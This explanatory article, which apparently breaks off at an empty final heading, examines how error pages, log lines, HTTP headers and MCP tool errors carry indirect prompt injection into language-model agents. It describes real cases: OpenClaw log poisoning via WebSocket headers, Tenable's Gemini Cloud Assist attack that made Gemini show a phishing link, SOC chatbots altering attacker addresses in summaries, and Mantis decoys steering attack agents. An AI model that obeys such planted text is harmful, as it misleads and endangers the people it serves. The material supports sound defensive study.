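# Error messages and protocol text as a route for prompt injection

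## How network text reaches a language model, and what prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack on programs that use large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots and coding assistants. Someone with no authority over the program puts text where the model will read it, worded to make the model do something the program's owner does not want. The usual examples involve web pages and emails, but models also read error pages, log lines and the headers sent with every web request. Engineers give them this material to find out why software broke, and outsiders can choose some of the words in it.

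A harmless example starts with a student who writes a script to check whether the links on her reading list still work. Web requests usually carry a User-Agent header that names the requesting program. As polite script authors do, the student fills hers in with the script's name and a request to email her if the script causes any trouble. One link points to a page that a bookshop has taken down, so the bookshop's server returns status 404 ("not found") and logs the time, the address she requested, the status, and an exact copy of her User-Agent. A week later, an engineer at the bookshop asks an AI assistant why the site has returned so many errors. The assistant opens the log and reads the student's request for an email among ten thousand other lines, though she is a stranger to the bookshop.

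Nothing has gone wrong so far. The server kept its usual record, and the student wrote her line for a human administrator. But her request is now in the assistant's context, which is all the text a model has available when it produces its next output. The assistant may ignore the sentence, mention it to the engineer, or send the email.

Her line is echoed input, which is text from a request that the receiving program copies into a log, an error or a reply. She sent it as protocol text, the material (such as addresses, headers and status lines) that a network protocol transmits along with the actual content. The server then recorded it in its telemetry, the logs and other records a system keeps of its own operation. The "not found" page that the server sent her is error text, a message that reports a failure.

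### The layers of a deployed system

A working assistant consists of several layers of programs, often run by different companies. The model is a large file of numbers. An inference server loads that file, accepts requests over the network and runs the model on them. Many firms put a gateway in front of the server, a relay that checks who is calling, counts usage and passes each request to one of several models. The application sits above the gateway. It is the program the engineer sees, and it composes the text sent to the model.

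Some applications are agents, in which the model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one turn of this loop. The model receives the task, a description of the available tools and the results of its earlier actions. It then writes either an answer in ordinary language or a structured request to use a tool, which is an outside program such as a search engine, a database or a log reader. The model cannot open a file itself, so it writes a request to open one. The ordinary code around the model, which the paper calls the orchestration layer, carries out the request and adds the result (the tool output) to the context. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, the agent receives reports of failures as well as successful results.

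The engineer's question travels from the application through the gateway to the inference server. The model's first output is a request for the log. The application's code runs the log reader, adds the returned lines to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the server. The model reads the student's words only on this second pass.

Any of these layers can produce an error, and the errors do not all go to the same place. If the gateway rejects a request because the bookshop's access key has expired, the error message goes back to the application's code, which may retry the request or show the message to the engineer. The model never runs, so it never receives the message. But when a tool fails, an agent's code has good reason to pass the error to the model, because the model has to choose the next step.

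The model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, with no layers. An application typically sends a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the system (the application's owner), the user, a tool or the model itself. The inference server joins these messages into one string, using special tokens or tags as role markers to carry the labels. It then splits the string into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and gives the model their numbers in a single sequence. In that sequence, the owner's instructions, the engineer's question and the student's sentence differ in their wording, their position and the markers around them. A program can send a database a command and a set of values separately, and the database will not run a value as a command, but a language model has no separate input for data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of attacks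 on machine learning (NIST (2025)), identifies this as the root cause of the problem, saying that generative models "combine the data and instruction channels".

Developers do train models to give some positions in the row more weight than others, so the labels have some effect. Dong and colleagues ran a small test of how much a label inside the text affects a model's behavior. They combined a task, a privacy policy, an invented customer profile, a memo and a required answer format in one labelled string. The memo, which stood for text an attacker could influence, presented certain protected fields of the profile as necessary for the job. The model then had to write the arguments of a tool call. Across five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models, the protected fields appeared in the arguments in 60 of 120 sessions. This happened in 20 of 30 sessions at the weakest of four policy levels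 and in 8 of 30 at the strictest, all 8 with Claude models.

Those are small numbers from synthetic data. Dong and colleagues also put everything into one string, and a real application that placed the policy in the system message might do better. A sternly worded sentence in the context lowered the rate of disclosure but did not eliminate it, which is roughly what one would expect if the model weighs the sentence as more text and no code enforces it.

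### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. A customer might tell the bookshop's chatbot to ignore its instructions and reveal them, or to do an unrelated task. Customers are allowed to use the chatbot, but they have no authority to overrule the shop that set it up. This is direct prompt injection, in which the hostile text arrives in the user's own message.

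In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which somebody other than the user writes the injected text. The attacker puts instructions into material that the model is likely to fetch while it works, without interacting with the application directly. They demonstrated this against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, against code-completion engines, and against test applications they built. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open, and they found that instructions on the page affected the model even when a human visitor could not see them.

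They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. In both cases, material that somebody meant as data ends up controlling the machine. But a processor executes a valid instruction every time, while a model may or may not follow an instruction in the text. The demonstrations show that the mechanism exists, but the systems they used are more than three years old, so they provide little evidence of how often it works on a current model.

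Greshake and colleagues described four ways of delivering such text. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves it in a public place, such as a website, a social media post or a code repository, and waits for a search to retrieve it. In active delivery, the attacker sends it to the victim, for instance in an email that a program processes automatically. The attacker can also trick users into pasting the text themselves, or hide it, for example by having a short first instruction fetch a longer one. Delivery through a log line is partly active and partly passive, because the outsider sends a request straight to the victim's server, but the text then stays in the log until somebody asks an assistant about the log.

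Later definitions share the same basic idea. NIST says indirect injection depends on "resource control", meaning the attacker controls something the system reads. It adds that the attacker is a third party and that the primary user is often the victim, whereas the older view treated the user as the attacker. Dong and colleagues list the carriers as web pages, documents, emails, retrieved records and tool responses. Tool responses matter most here because an agent receives both log contents and errors from failed calls in that form.

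The definitions differ on whether prompt injection requires intent. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. In its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the vulnerability occurs when prompts change a model's behaviour "in unintended ways", whether or not a human could read them. That would cover the student if the assistant did write to her, because the bookshop did not intend it to, even though she attacked nobody. Dong and colleagues treat prompt injection as a kind of attack, which requires somebody to construct the text for that purpose. The narrower sense is more useful for questions about attackers, so prompt injection here means text that somebody without authority places in a model's context to change what the model does. Accidental cases are still worth watching because the text reaches the model by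 the same route.

OWASP (2026) has since announced a new edition of its list for LLM applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that practitioners had ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, despite relatively few recorded incidents. The ranking therefore reflects practitioners' concern rather than the damage done.

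### Attack surface, vulnerability and exploit

Whether error text is an "attack surface" depends on how the term is defined. NIST's glossary of security terms defines an attack surface as a set of points on the boundary of a system, part of a system or an environment where an attacker can "try to enter, cause an effect on ..." it. Because the definition only requires that an attacker can try, a point can be part of the attack surface even if no attack there has ever succeeded.

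The idea began informally at Microsoft, where Michael Howard compared versions of Windows by counting the features that attackers commonly used. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, turned it into a definition that needs no such expert list. They begin with a system and its environment, which contains three things: a user, who stands for the adversary; a data store, which holds files and other lasting items; and the other systems nearby. The attack surface of the system in that environment is then a triple (M, C, I):

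- M is the set of entry points and exit points, the pieces of code through which data comes in or goes out.
- C is the set of channels, such as network sockets, by which an outsider can connect.
- I is the set of untrusted data items, lasting items such as files that the system reads from or writes to the shared store.

An entry point is direct if it takes data straight from the environment, and indirect if it gets that data from another entry point inside the system.

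For the bookshop's web server, the code that accepts requests is a direct entry point, the network connection is a channel, and the code that writes the log is an exit point (Manadhata and Wing give a method that writes to a log file as an example of one). The assistant is a separate system with its own attack surface. Its log reader is a direct entry point because it takes data from the data store, and the code that passes the log lines on to the model is an indirect one. The student's words reach the assistant even though she has no connection to it and may not know that it exists.

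The bookshop's log does not quite fit Manadhata and Wing's description of the lasting items as visible to both the system and the adversary, because the student cannot open it; the web server writes to it on her behalf. But their definition counts code that reads from the store as a direct entry point regardless of who wrote the data, so the log reader is still part of the attack surface.

Manadhata and Wing also weigh each point of the surface by the damage an attacker could do with it, relative to the effort of gaining the access rights to use it. They estimate damage from privilege, so code that runs with full administrator rights weighs more than code that does not. In the bookshop example, the effort is close to nothing, since anybody who can request a page can write in the User-Agent. The damage depends on what the assistant is permitted to do.

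They also prove that if one of two otherwise equal systems has a larger attack surface in the same environment, it has more potential attacks. Connecting a log reader to an assistant therefore adds potential attacks, even if nobody has ever carried one out. The result is weaker than it sounds because they count any run in which data enters or leaves the system as a potential attack, which would include the student's link check. They also say that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities.

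A vulnerability, by contrast, is a weakness that somebody could exploit or trigger, according to most of the more than a dozen definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* entry. The *Vulnerability* page of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which handles reports of software flaws, gives a broader definition: a "set of conditions or behaviors" that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The causes it lists include software defects, configuration, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. The broader definition suits this subject because the bookshop's server and the assistant may each work exactly as their makers specified, and the trouble may come only from joining them.

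CERT/CC defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. In prompt injection, the equivalent can be a sentence in plain English, which takes much less skill to write than an exploit for a conventional flaw. The bookshop's attack surface therefore includes the assistant that reads its logs. If the assistant tends to obey text it finds there, and its permissions make that dangerous, the combination would be a vulnerability, and a log line written to take advantage of it would be an exploit.

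### Four conditions

Error and protocol text gives an attacker a usable route into a model only if four things are true together:

1. An outsider can write some of the text.
2. Some program carries that text into the model's context.
3. The text steers the model, so that it does something it would not otherwise have done.
4. The steering has a harmful effect, from which the attacker gains.

These four points are a working division for this discussion, and no standards body has endorsed it. Separating them is useful because each is settled by different means, and the single question "are error messages dangerous?" mixes them up. Whether an outsider can write into a field depends on how the protocol works and what the server copies, which one can usually find out by reading the specification or the code. Whether the text reaches the model's context depends on how the agent is built. Whether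 it steers the model is a statistical question that requires experiments, and the answer may change with every new model. The harm depends on the agent's permissions.

The student's line meets the first two conditions and might meet the third if the assistant is easily influenced. It doesn't meet the fourth, because nobody is trying to gain anything.

A low success rate offers little protection against planted text when an attacker can easily make many attempts. Suppose a planted line steers a model once in every hundred readings, and an attacker arranges for 200 readings. If the readings were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real readings are not independent, since a model that ignores a sentence once will probably ignore it again, so the true chance could be a good deal lower. An attacker can raise it by varying the wording.

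Each of the four conditions depends on more than the error message itself. Three bookshops could have the same server software, log and model but differ in what the assistant reads and what it can do. In the first, a script counts the errors by status code and gives the assistant only the totals. Outsiders can still write freely in the log, but none of their words reach the context. (Counting by requested address would let their words in, because whoever sends a request chooses the address.) The second shop gives its assistant the raw lines but lets it do nothing except answer the engineer. A planted line can mislead the engineer, which may be bad enough, but the assistant cannot act on it. The third shop gives its assistant the raw lines and a command line with administrator rights, so every condition is already met except steering, which depends on how the model responds when tested.

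Security practice already recognizes that whether a flaw can be exploited may depend on the particular installation. CERT/CC distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it, because a flaw may be exploitable only in a special configuration, and copies without that configuration are unaffected. Manadhata and Wing likewise define an attack surface only with respect to a given environment. Catalogues of software weaknesses classify kinds of flaw, so an entry does not show that any particular system is vulnerable.

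A change to the deployment can also increase the harm an attacker can do, even if the error text stays the same. If the shop whose assistant could only answer questions gives it a tool for restarting servers, an attacker who steers the assistant can now take the shop offline, though the log format and the student's line haven't changed.

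## Who chooses the words in an error message or a protocol field

The student could write in the bookshop's log because whoever sends a request over HTTP, the protocol of the web, also writes it. A browser fills in most of a request automatically and in conventional ways, but an attacker can write a client that sends almost anything, often limited only by the syntax of each field and the length the server accepts. Similarly, whoever runs a website chooses the words it sends back to a visiting agent.

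### What a client can write

An HTTP request starts with a method, such as GET, and a target, usually a path with an optional query. The headers follow, each a named line of text, and some requests also have a body with the contents of a form or an upload. The table lists the fields that outsiders can most easily fill. The lengths are typical defaults, which administrators can change.

| Field | What it normally holds | Limits on the sender | Where the text usually goes |
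|---|---|---|---|
| Path | The page the client wants | No raw spaces or line breaks; about 8,000 characters together with the query | Access logs, "not found" pages |
| Query | Search terms and form values | As for the path | Access logs, application errors |
| User-Agent | The name of the requesting program | One line, often up to 8,000 characters | Access logs |
| Referer | The address of the page that held the link | Should be a web address, but many servers log whatever arrives | Access logs |
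| Origin | The site whose page made the request | Should be a short address, but many servers don't check | Logs of rejected connections |
| Body | Forms, files, structured data | Almost any text, often up to megabytes | Validation errors and exceptions, seldom access logs |
| Attempted username | The name someone typed at a failed login | Whatever the login form accepts | Security logs |

The path can hold whole sentences. A web address cannot contain a space, so clients encode each one as a percent sign and two digits, but a model can usually read English in that form, and some applications decode it before they log it. An attacker can also separate the words with hyphens, which wouldn't look odd, since the bookshop may well have a page whose address ends in "how-to-mend-a-broken-spine". The page doesn't need to exist. A request for a missing page produces a "not found" entry, and engineers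 look for those entries when a site returns too many errors.

The widely used web servers Apache and nginx share a predefined log format called "combined". Each line holds the client's network address, any username sent with the request, the time, the method and target, the status, the size of the reply, the Referer and the User-Agent. The server determines the time, status and size, and the sender chooses nearly everything else. The network address is hard to fake on a direct connection, but some applications take it from the X-Forwarded-For header, which relays use to pass on the original client's address. A client can also send that header, with any text in it.

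The formal grammar of the User-Agent field allows product names followed by optional comments in parentheses, and the comments are almost free text. In a 2011 mailing-list discussion of the HTTP standard that included Anderson, one participant called the comments in registered User-Agents "an utter mess", with at least three conventions in use. In 2010, Nottingham had circulated wording that encouraged developers to keep the field short, because long values make requests larger and help websites identify users. This is advice for developers of honest clients and sets no limit that a server could enforce.

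Request bodies seldom appear in access logs, but they often appear in errors. *CWE-117* (2006), an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses that the non-profit MITRE maintains, includes an example of a web application that expects a whole number and logs any input it can't convert to one. An outsider can therefore put free text in the log through a field that accepts only numbers. GCVE's *Improper Output Neutralization for Logs*, a page in a vulnerability database, records a similar case from 2020. Web applications built with one version of a code generator logged every invalid password reset, including the email address the visitor typed. The reset function was public, so the visitor needed no account.

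Developers can report a bad value without repeating it. *Problem Details for HTTP APIs* (Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, 2023) gives an example of a client sending 42.3 as someone's age. The reply contains the rule (the value must be a positive integer) and a pointer to the age field, but not the number. Many programs do repeat the value because it helps whoever has to fix the fault.

Outsiders can also put text in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as a website's into network addresses. Each part of a name between dots can have up to 63 characters and a whole name about 253, and host names conventionally use only letters, digits and hyphens. These limits leave little room for text, but the owner of a domain can create any number of names under it without asking anybody. If a server looks up the name for a visitor's address and logs it, whoever administers that address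 chose the words in the log. A failed lookup often produces an error that repeats the name. DNS also has text records, which hold free text, so an agent that inspects a stranger's domain may receive ordinary prose.

### What a server can send back

An HTTP status code has only three digits, so a server can send a false code but cannot put a sentence in it. In HTTP/1.1, an optional reason phrase follows the code. It is normally something like "Not Found", but the server's operator can replace it with other words. The newer HTTP/2 and HTTP/3 have no reason phrase.

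The server's operator has much more freedom in other parts of the reply. A redirect contains the address the client should go to next, and the operator can write in that address as freely as a client can write in a path. The Server header, which names the server's software, follows the same loose grammar as the User-Agent. In other protocols, administrators can edit service banners, the greetings that file servers and remote-login servers send. The error page can hold anything. Under the HTTP standard, its content usually describes the error and suggests steps for resolving it, so an instruction in an error page is not suspicious in itself.

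RFC 9457, by Nottingham and colleagues, defines a format that describes an error as a small object of named values. The "type" is an address that identifies the kind of problem, "status" repeats the status code, and "title" is a short summary that should stay the same each time the problem occurs. An optional "detail" explains the particular case, and "instance" identifies it. Developers may add their own values, called extensions.

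Nottingham and colleagues wanted "detail" to help the client correct the problem, but they advise client software not to parse it for information. The software should get that information from the extensions and must ignore any it does not recognize. It should not automatically open the address in "type", except when a developer wants the documentation. Those rules suit a conventional program, which reads values by name and ignores the rest. If an agent puts the whole object into the model's context, the model receives "detail" and every unfamiliar extension. The agent's code could remove them first, but "detail" is often the most useful part.

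The security advice in "Problem Details for HTTP APIs" is mostly about leaks, such as a dump of internal state that helps an attacker understand the server. It also warns that the status code in the problem object may differ from the one in the HTTP response. The document doesn't discuss servers that write text to mislead their clients, although it does expect clients to act on what they receive. In its main example, a shop refuses a purchase because the customer's balance is 30 and the item costs 50. The reply includes links to accounts that the customer can top up, and the document suggests that the client might respond by transferring more credit. A dishonest server could put its own link there.

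### Error pages written for agents

Some error pages now exist to give instructions to agents. Cloudflare (2026), a company that relays and filters traffic for many websites, announced in March that it would return its own errors in the structured RFC 9457 format to clients that request it. It also offers them in Markdown, a lightly formatted plain text. Browsers still get the usual page. For a "too many requests" error, Cloudflare counted 14,252 tokens in the browser page, 221 in the Markdown version and 256 in the RFC 9457 version.

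The new replies contain fields for the type of error, whether a retry could help, how long to wait and whether the site's owner has to act. They also contain advice under the heading "What You Should Do". Cloudflare advises an agent that has sent too many requests to wait 30 seconds, double the wait after each further refusal, and stop to reassess after five failed retries. It advises an agent that has been deliberately blocked not to retry, and to contact the site's owner if the block was unexpected. Cloudflare sorts these errors into ten categories, each with a recommended action, and its announcement calls the pages "instructions for the agentic web". In April, Cloudflare (2026) announced an extension to ten more error codes, for cases where it cannot reach the website's own server or interpret its response.

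This is sensible advice that helps agents behave better on websites, so an agent's developer cannot simply treat every instruction in an error as an attack. But the format does not prove who wrote the words, because any web server can send the same fields, including the one that marks an error as Cloudflare's. Even on a site that uses Cloudflare, errors from the site's own server pass through unchanged. According to Cloudflare's documentation, an owner who uploads a custom error page and sets no further rules replaces the default text for every client, whichever format the client requested.

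Cloudflare's sample code for agents avoids part of the difficulty because it uses no model. An ordinary program reads the named fields, then waits, passes the problem to a person or gives up. A hostile server could still imitate the fields, and since the sample accepts any whole number of seconds, the program might wait a very long time. But no wording in the advice could make the program do anything other than these three things.

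### Decoys that addressed attacking agents

Researchers had already used servers' replies to steer hostile agents. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, described Mantis, a program that defends a computer by planting prompt injections for the agents that attack it. Mantis runs decoys beside the real services, including a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a web login page that displays a database error from the start. The error suggests the page would pass an attacker's commands straight to the database. Mantis can also add text to the decoy's Server header suggesting that the service is vulnerable.

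Mantis sends its main instructions only after the agent has broken into a decoy, in the decoy's next reply, so a visitor who merely looks around does not receive them. It hides them with terminal control codes and with comments that browsers do not display, so a person sees an ordinary reply, but the agent receives the instructions in the raw text.

Pasquini and colleagues tested three open-source attack agents against three deliberately easy training machines. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, and two also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with ten runs of each combination. Without Mantis, the agents captured their target in at least six of ten runs, and usually in nine or ten. With Mantis, they succeeded in fewer than 3% of runs. Mantis worked as intended in about 95% of runs, either making the agent open a way into the attacker's computer or trapping it in an endless tree of fake folders.

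Most failures happened because the agent could not break into the decoy and moved on to another service, so it never received the planted text. In those runs, the second of the four conditions failed, not the third.

These high rates come from 2024 models and from agents whose task was to follow up any sign of weakness on an unfamiliar machine. The planted text gave them more of what they were looking for, so the 95% rate cannot be assumed to apply to a support assistant that meets an odd sentence in an error page. The experiment does show that a server's operator can put chosen words into headers, greetings, page comments and login replies, and that an agent may read them even when a person at the same screen would not. The following year, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used a hostile web server's replies to steer a security-testing agent.

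### The OpenClaw log flaw

OpenClaw provides a documented case of the reverse direction, from client to server. It is an open-source personal assistant that can read messages, use connected accounts and run commands on its owner's computer. *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026), by the European security company Eye Security, describes how the company's researchers installed the assistant, misconfigured it and asked it for help. The assistant found the mistakes by reading its own logs. When the researchers looked at the same logs, they saw thousands of warnings, some with User-Agent values that had come from outside.

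OpenClaw accepts connections over WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a line open so that both ends can send messages at any time. A WebSocket connection starts as an HTTP request and therefore has headers. The flaw worked like this:

1. A client that can reach OpenClaw over the network opens a connection and puts chosen text in the Origin or User-Agent header. It needs no password.
2. The connection closes before the client has completed OpenClaw's own handshake, the exchange in which it would have to identify itself.
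3. OpenClaw logs a warning that includes both headers exactly as they arrived.
4. Some time later, the owner asks the assistant why something isn't working.
5. The assistant opens its log, and the stranger's text enters the model's context.

Refusing strangers access did not help, because OpenClaw wrote this warning when a client had failed to get in. The Origin header should hold only a short web address, but the researchers found that they could send almost 14,800 characters in it, which is several pages of prose. According to data they cited from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, strangers could reach more than 10,000 OpenClaw installations online. That count does not show how many owners ever asked the assistant to read its log.

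In their demonstration, the researchers put a long set of instructions in the Origin header and surrounded it with text styled like OpenClaw's log, so that it might pass for a separate record. They then asked their assistant, running in a sandbox, to debug the installation. The assistant read the planted text, warned them of a possible prompt injection and did not follow the instructions. In a shorter account from the same company, *Log poisoning in AI agents*, Kerkhofs (2026) likewise reports that OpenClaw's guardrails detected the attempt and that the team could not directly execute commands.

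The researchers showed that an outsider could write the text and that it reached the context, but not that it steered the model. In their longer account, which is slightly more guarded on this point than the shorter one, they write that they were "not able to reliably" make the model act on the instructions, which leaves open whether it ever did. Neither account includes the number of attempts, so readers cannot estimate a success rate. The researchers argued that a determined attacker with that much space could write something more convincing, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

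The maintainers published their advisory, *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (GitHub, 2026), on the same day as the researchers' account. They rated the severity as low and confirmed the flaw in all versions up to 2026.2.12. Version 2026.2.13 removes control and formatting characters from the headers before logging them, and truncates long headers.

### Breaking the log's format and misleading its reader

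The advisory classifies the flaw under *CWE-117*, the catalogue entry that also contains the failed number conversion. That entry covers log injection, a problem much older than language models, and the OpenClaw case only partly fits it.

A typical log has one event per line. Suppose the bookshop's login page copies attempted usernames into such a log without cleaning them, and someone submits a username containing a line break. The text after the break then starts a new line. If the attacker has formatted it like a genuine entry, the log now contains an event that never happened, perhaps a successful login by the owner. Every program that reads the log will count the fake entry, and an engineer can't tell it from the real ones. *CWE-117* calls this log forging.

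Exploit Intel's *Improper Output Neutralization for Logs* lists 98 vulnerabilities of this type. One was in flask-cors, an add-on for web applications, where the line break could come in the path of a request. Another, in NVIDIA's inference server Triton, could let an attacker run code there and had a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The standard fix is to encode special characters, so that a line break in a username appears in the log as a visible symbol instead of starting a new line.

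The student's User-Agent doesn't break any rule of this kind. It is a single line of ordinary characters in the field meant for it, so any program that parses the log will assign it to the right field of the right request. Encoding would leave it unchanged. It can cause trouble only through its meaning, when a reader treats a stranger's request as something to act on. An engineer who knows the format can tell from the position of the words that a visitor supplied them. A model may work that out too, but the field names and quotation marks it would rely on are tokens in the same sequence as the student's sentence.

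OpenClaw's fix therefore handles one of the two problems better than the other. Removing control characters stops a header from breaking out of its place in the log, and the length limit rules out pages of instructions, but a short instruction in plain text would still get through. The maintainers also tell users to treat logs as untrusted input during AI-assisted debugging and never to carry out instructions from them automatically, which addresses the remaining risk.

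The server rejected any header with a real line break, so the researchers typed the symbols that programmers use to represent one, followed by a fake log record. A program that splits the log only at real line breaks would still read the result as a single record, but a model is not bound by that rule and could treat the fake record as a separate one.

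## How error and debug text enters the model's context

A stranger's sentence in the bookshop's log cannot affect a model until a program puts it in the model's context. Usually that program is the application, which runs the tools the model asks for and, as OpenAI's *Function calling* describes, sends their output to the model in a second request. Before making that request, the application can shorten, replace or drop the output. Developers have little to decide about a successful result, since the model asked for it, but they have made quite different choices about failures.

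### Tool errors under the Model Context Protocol

MCP divides failures into protocol errors and tool execution errors. (In MCP, a "server" is a program that offers tools and a "client" is the part of an agent that calls them, so an MCP server is not an inference server.)

A protocol error usually means something is wrong with the request itself. The agent may have asked for a tool that doesn't exist, or left out a required part of the message. The MCP server then replies with a numeric code and a short message instead of a result.

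A tool execution error means the request made sense but the tool could not carry it out, perhaps because an outside service was down or a value was out of range. The MCP server returns the error as text in an ordinary result, with the isError field set to true. In an example from the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool rejects a departure date in the past and returns a sentence stating the rule and the current date.

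Under the specification, clients "SHOULD" give tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself. They "MAY" also give it protocol errors, which are less likely to help. In technical standards, "should" means developers need a good reason to do otherwise, and "may" leaves the choice to them. An agent that follows the specification therefore normally puts the text of tool execution errors into the model's context.

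More errors reach the model now than under earlier editions of the standard. One earlier edition classed "invalid arguments" as protocol errors and "invalid input data" as tool execution errors, and developers could reasonably disagree about which applied. In August 2025, a developer proposed treating both as tool execution errors (fredericbarthelet (2025), in *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*). His example was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. When a user gave a day and month without a year, Cursor typically sent a date in 2024, then repeated the failing call three times because the client's code had caught the error and not passed the explanation to the model. The maintainers accepted the proposal, and the November edition (Model Context Protocol (2025)) lists validation errors as tool execution errors.

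The proposal lists four benefits, including more completed tasks and fewer repeated calls, but does not discuss security. Validation errors often repeat input, so the change made agents work better but also let more outside text into the model's context. The specification requires MCP servers to "sanitize tool outputs", but this, like encoding log entries, would probably leave a plain sentence such as the student's unchanged.

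Agent developers had the same reason to pass errors on. In *Render full MCP errors to the model*, Peal (2025) changed the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after the model kept sending a string to a tool that needed structured data. The model could not correct the mistake because it had not received the full error. Peal called it "crucial" that the model receive it.

### What agent frameworks do with an exception

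When a program cannot continue, it often raises an exception, a signal with a message about the fault. The official MCP library for TypeScript catches any exception that a tool's code raises and puts its message in the result as text for the model. According to the library's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a tool's code cannot produce a protocol error even deliberately, except when the user has to open a web page. A developer who has never considered what the model should read may therefore be giving it text from a database driver or a network library.

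A tool can declare the form of its output in advance. A stock checker, for example, might declare that it returns only a single whole number. The library normally checks results against this declaration, but it skips the check for results marked as errors. A tool that returns only numbers when it works can therefore pass free text to the model when it fails.

Exception messages can contain outside text even when they look like routine output. In requests, a popular Python library, the standard error for a failed web request combines the status code, the reason phrase and the final address after any redirects. The server's operator can choose the wording of the reason phrase and the address, so an agent that receives only this error line still receives text the operator can control.

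LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, is more selective. LangChain's *ToolNode* documents the component that runs tools and its error setting. By default, the component catches errors caused by invalid arguments from the model and sends the model a description of the problem. It does not catch errors that occur while the tool is running, which go to the application's own code. That code may stop the run or try again, for example. If the developer sets the error setting to True, the component catches every error and sends the model the exception's details. The developer can also limit it to certain types of exception or give it a fixed message to send instead.

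Suppose the bookshop's assistant has a tool that checks prices on a publisher's website, and the publisher's server returns an error message containing hostile instructions, which the tool repeats in an exception. With LangGraph's default, the exception goes to the application and the instructions stay out of the model's context. With the option set to True, the model receives them. With the MCP library, the model receives them if the client follows the specification.

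Microsoft's library for .NET programs sends the model a generic error message by default. Developers can add the full exception message to the chat history by turning on the IncludeDetailedErrors setting. Microsoft's *Handle invalid function input from AI models* suggests leaving it off in production because exceptions may contain secrets, such as database login details. A comment in the library's source code, *FunctionInvokingChatClient.cs*, adds that a model cannot disclose details to the user if it never received them.

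Microsoft's stated concern is that the model could leak the text of error messages, but the default setting also keeps any attacker's text in those messages from reaching the model. Developers can easily undo this protection by accident. The sample code for custom error handling, on the same page as the warning, catches every exception and returns its message to the model, so a developer who copies it loses the protection without changing the setting.

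These defaults apply only when a call fails. The bookshop's log reader succeeded when it returned the student's sentence, because it was reading a file full of errors. A tool that fetches web pages may also return the text of a "not found" page as an ordinary result, and a tool that runs commands may return a stack trace, the list of functions that were active when a program crashed. A developer who hides every exception from the model could therefore still pass it thousands of error messages a day.

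### Gemini Cloud Assist

Google Cloud rents out computing services and logs the requests they receive. Customers can ask Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant built on Google's Gemini models, to explain those logs. The security company Tenable reports in *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) that an outsider could use the logs to inject prompts into the assistant. Tenable's longer account, *The Trifecta* (2025), describes how its researchers noticed that the assistant read the raw log entries, not just summary information.

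They set up a mock victim with a cloud function, a small program that runs whenever somebody sends it a web request. The attack then went like this:

1. The researchers sent the function a request with planted instructions in the User-Agent header.
2. Google Cloud's logging service recorded the header with the rest of the request.
3. Playing the victim, the researchers opened the log viewer and clicked "Explain this log entry".
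4. The application put the entry, including the header, into the prompt it sent to Gemini.
5. Gemini wrote a summary that included the researchers' message and a link to a phishing page, a fake page meant to collect passwords.

Even without a click on that button, an ordinary question about a function's latest run, or about why an app was failing for some users, could make the assistant fetch the log. In the OpenClaw case, a stranger's text also sat in a log until the owner asked for help. OpenClaw's model recognized the attempt, while Gemini carried out the instructions.

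The researchers began the planted text with the punctuation that closes a field in the log's data format, so that Gemini would read the rest as an instruction and not as the name of a browser. The interface showed the victim only a shortened version of the prompt. The victim could have recognized the planted words as a visitor's text, but was unlikely to see them without opening "Additional prompt details".

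Tenable lists ten kinds of Google Cloud service where an outsider could plant text this way if the service was open to the internet. An attacker could also send the same header to many customers at once without an account with any of them. The researchers suggest that planted instructions could have made Gemini look up a customer's cloud resources or misconfigured permissions and put the findings in a link. They say this "should be possible" because Gemini had permission to query that information, but they do not report doing it. They did demonstrate the phishing link, but do not say how many attempts it took.

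Tenable reported the flaw, which it rated as medium risk, on 19 December 2024. Google confirmed it on 2 January 2025, paid a bounty in February and announced a fix on 5 March. According to Tenable, Google stopped displaying clickable links in log summaries, so the reader now sees the address as plain text. This makes the phishing attack less convincing. But the fix, as Tenable describes it, applies to the model's output, so it doesn't stop a stranger's header from entering the context or prevent a false summary.

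LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes three short demonstrations by SpiderLabs, the security company's research team, that aimed to produce false summaries. A consultant gave log entries from August 2025 to chatbots meant to help security analysts. He planted instructions in a web request, in the username of a failed remote login, and in the username and domain of a failed Windows login. Each chatbot followed them and changed the attacker's network address in its summary. In the Windows case, the chatbot also named the wrong computer, one that apparently belonged to the payroll department.

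Anyone who can reach a login prompt can create these entries by failing to log in, without having an account. The consultant entered 120 characters in each of the two Windows fields, and all 240 appeared in the log, although he had read that Windows usernames were limited to 20. Microsoft told him that this did not meet its threshold for an immediate fix.

LevelBlue does not name the models and shows only one response to each log entry. The instructions to the chatbots contained no warning that outsiders could write to the logs. The results are weak evidence of how often such text works, but they show that failed logins, like web requests, can carry it into a model's context.

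### A request that fails before the model runs

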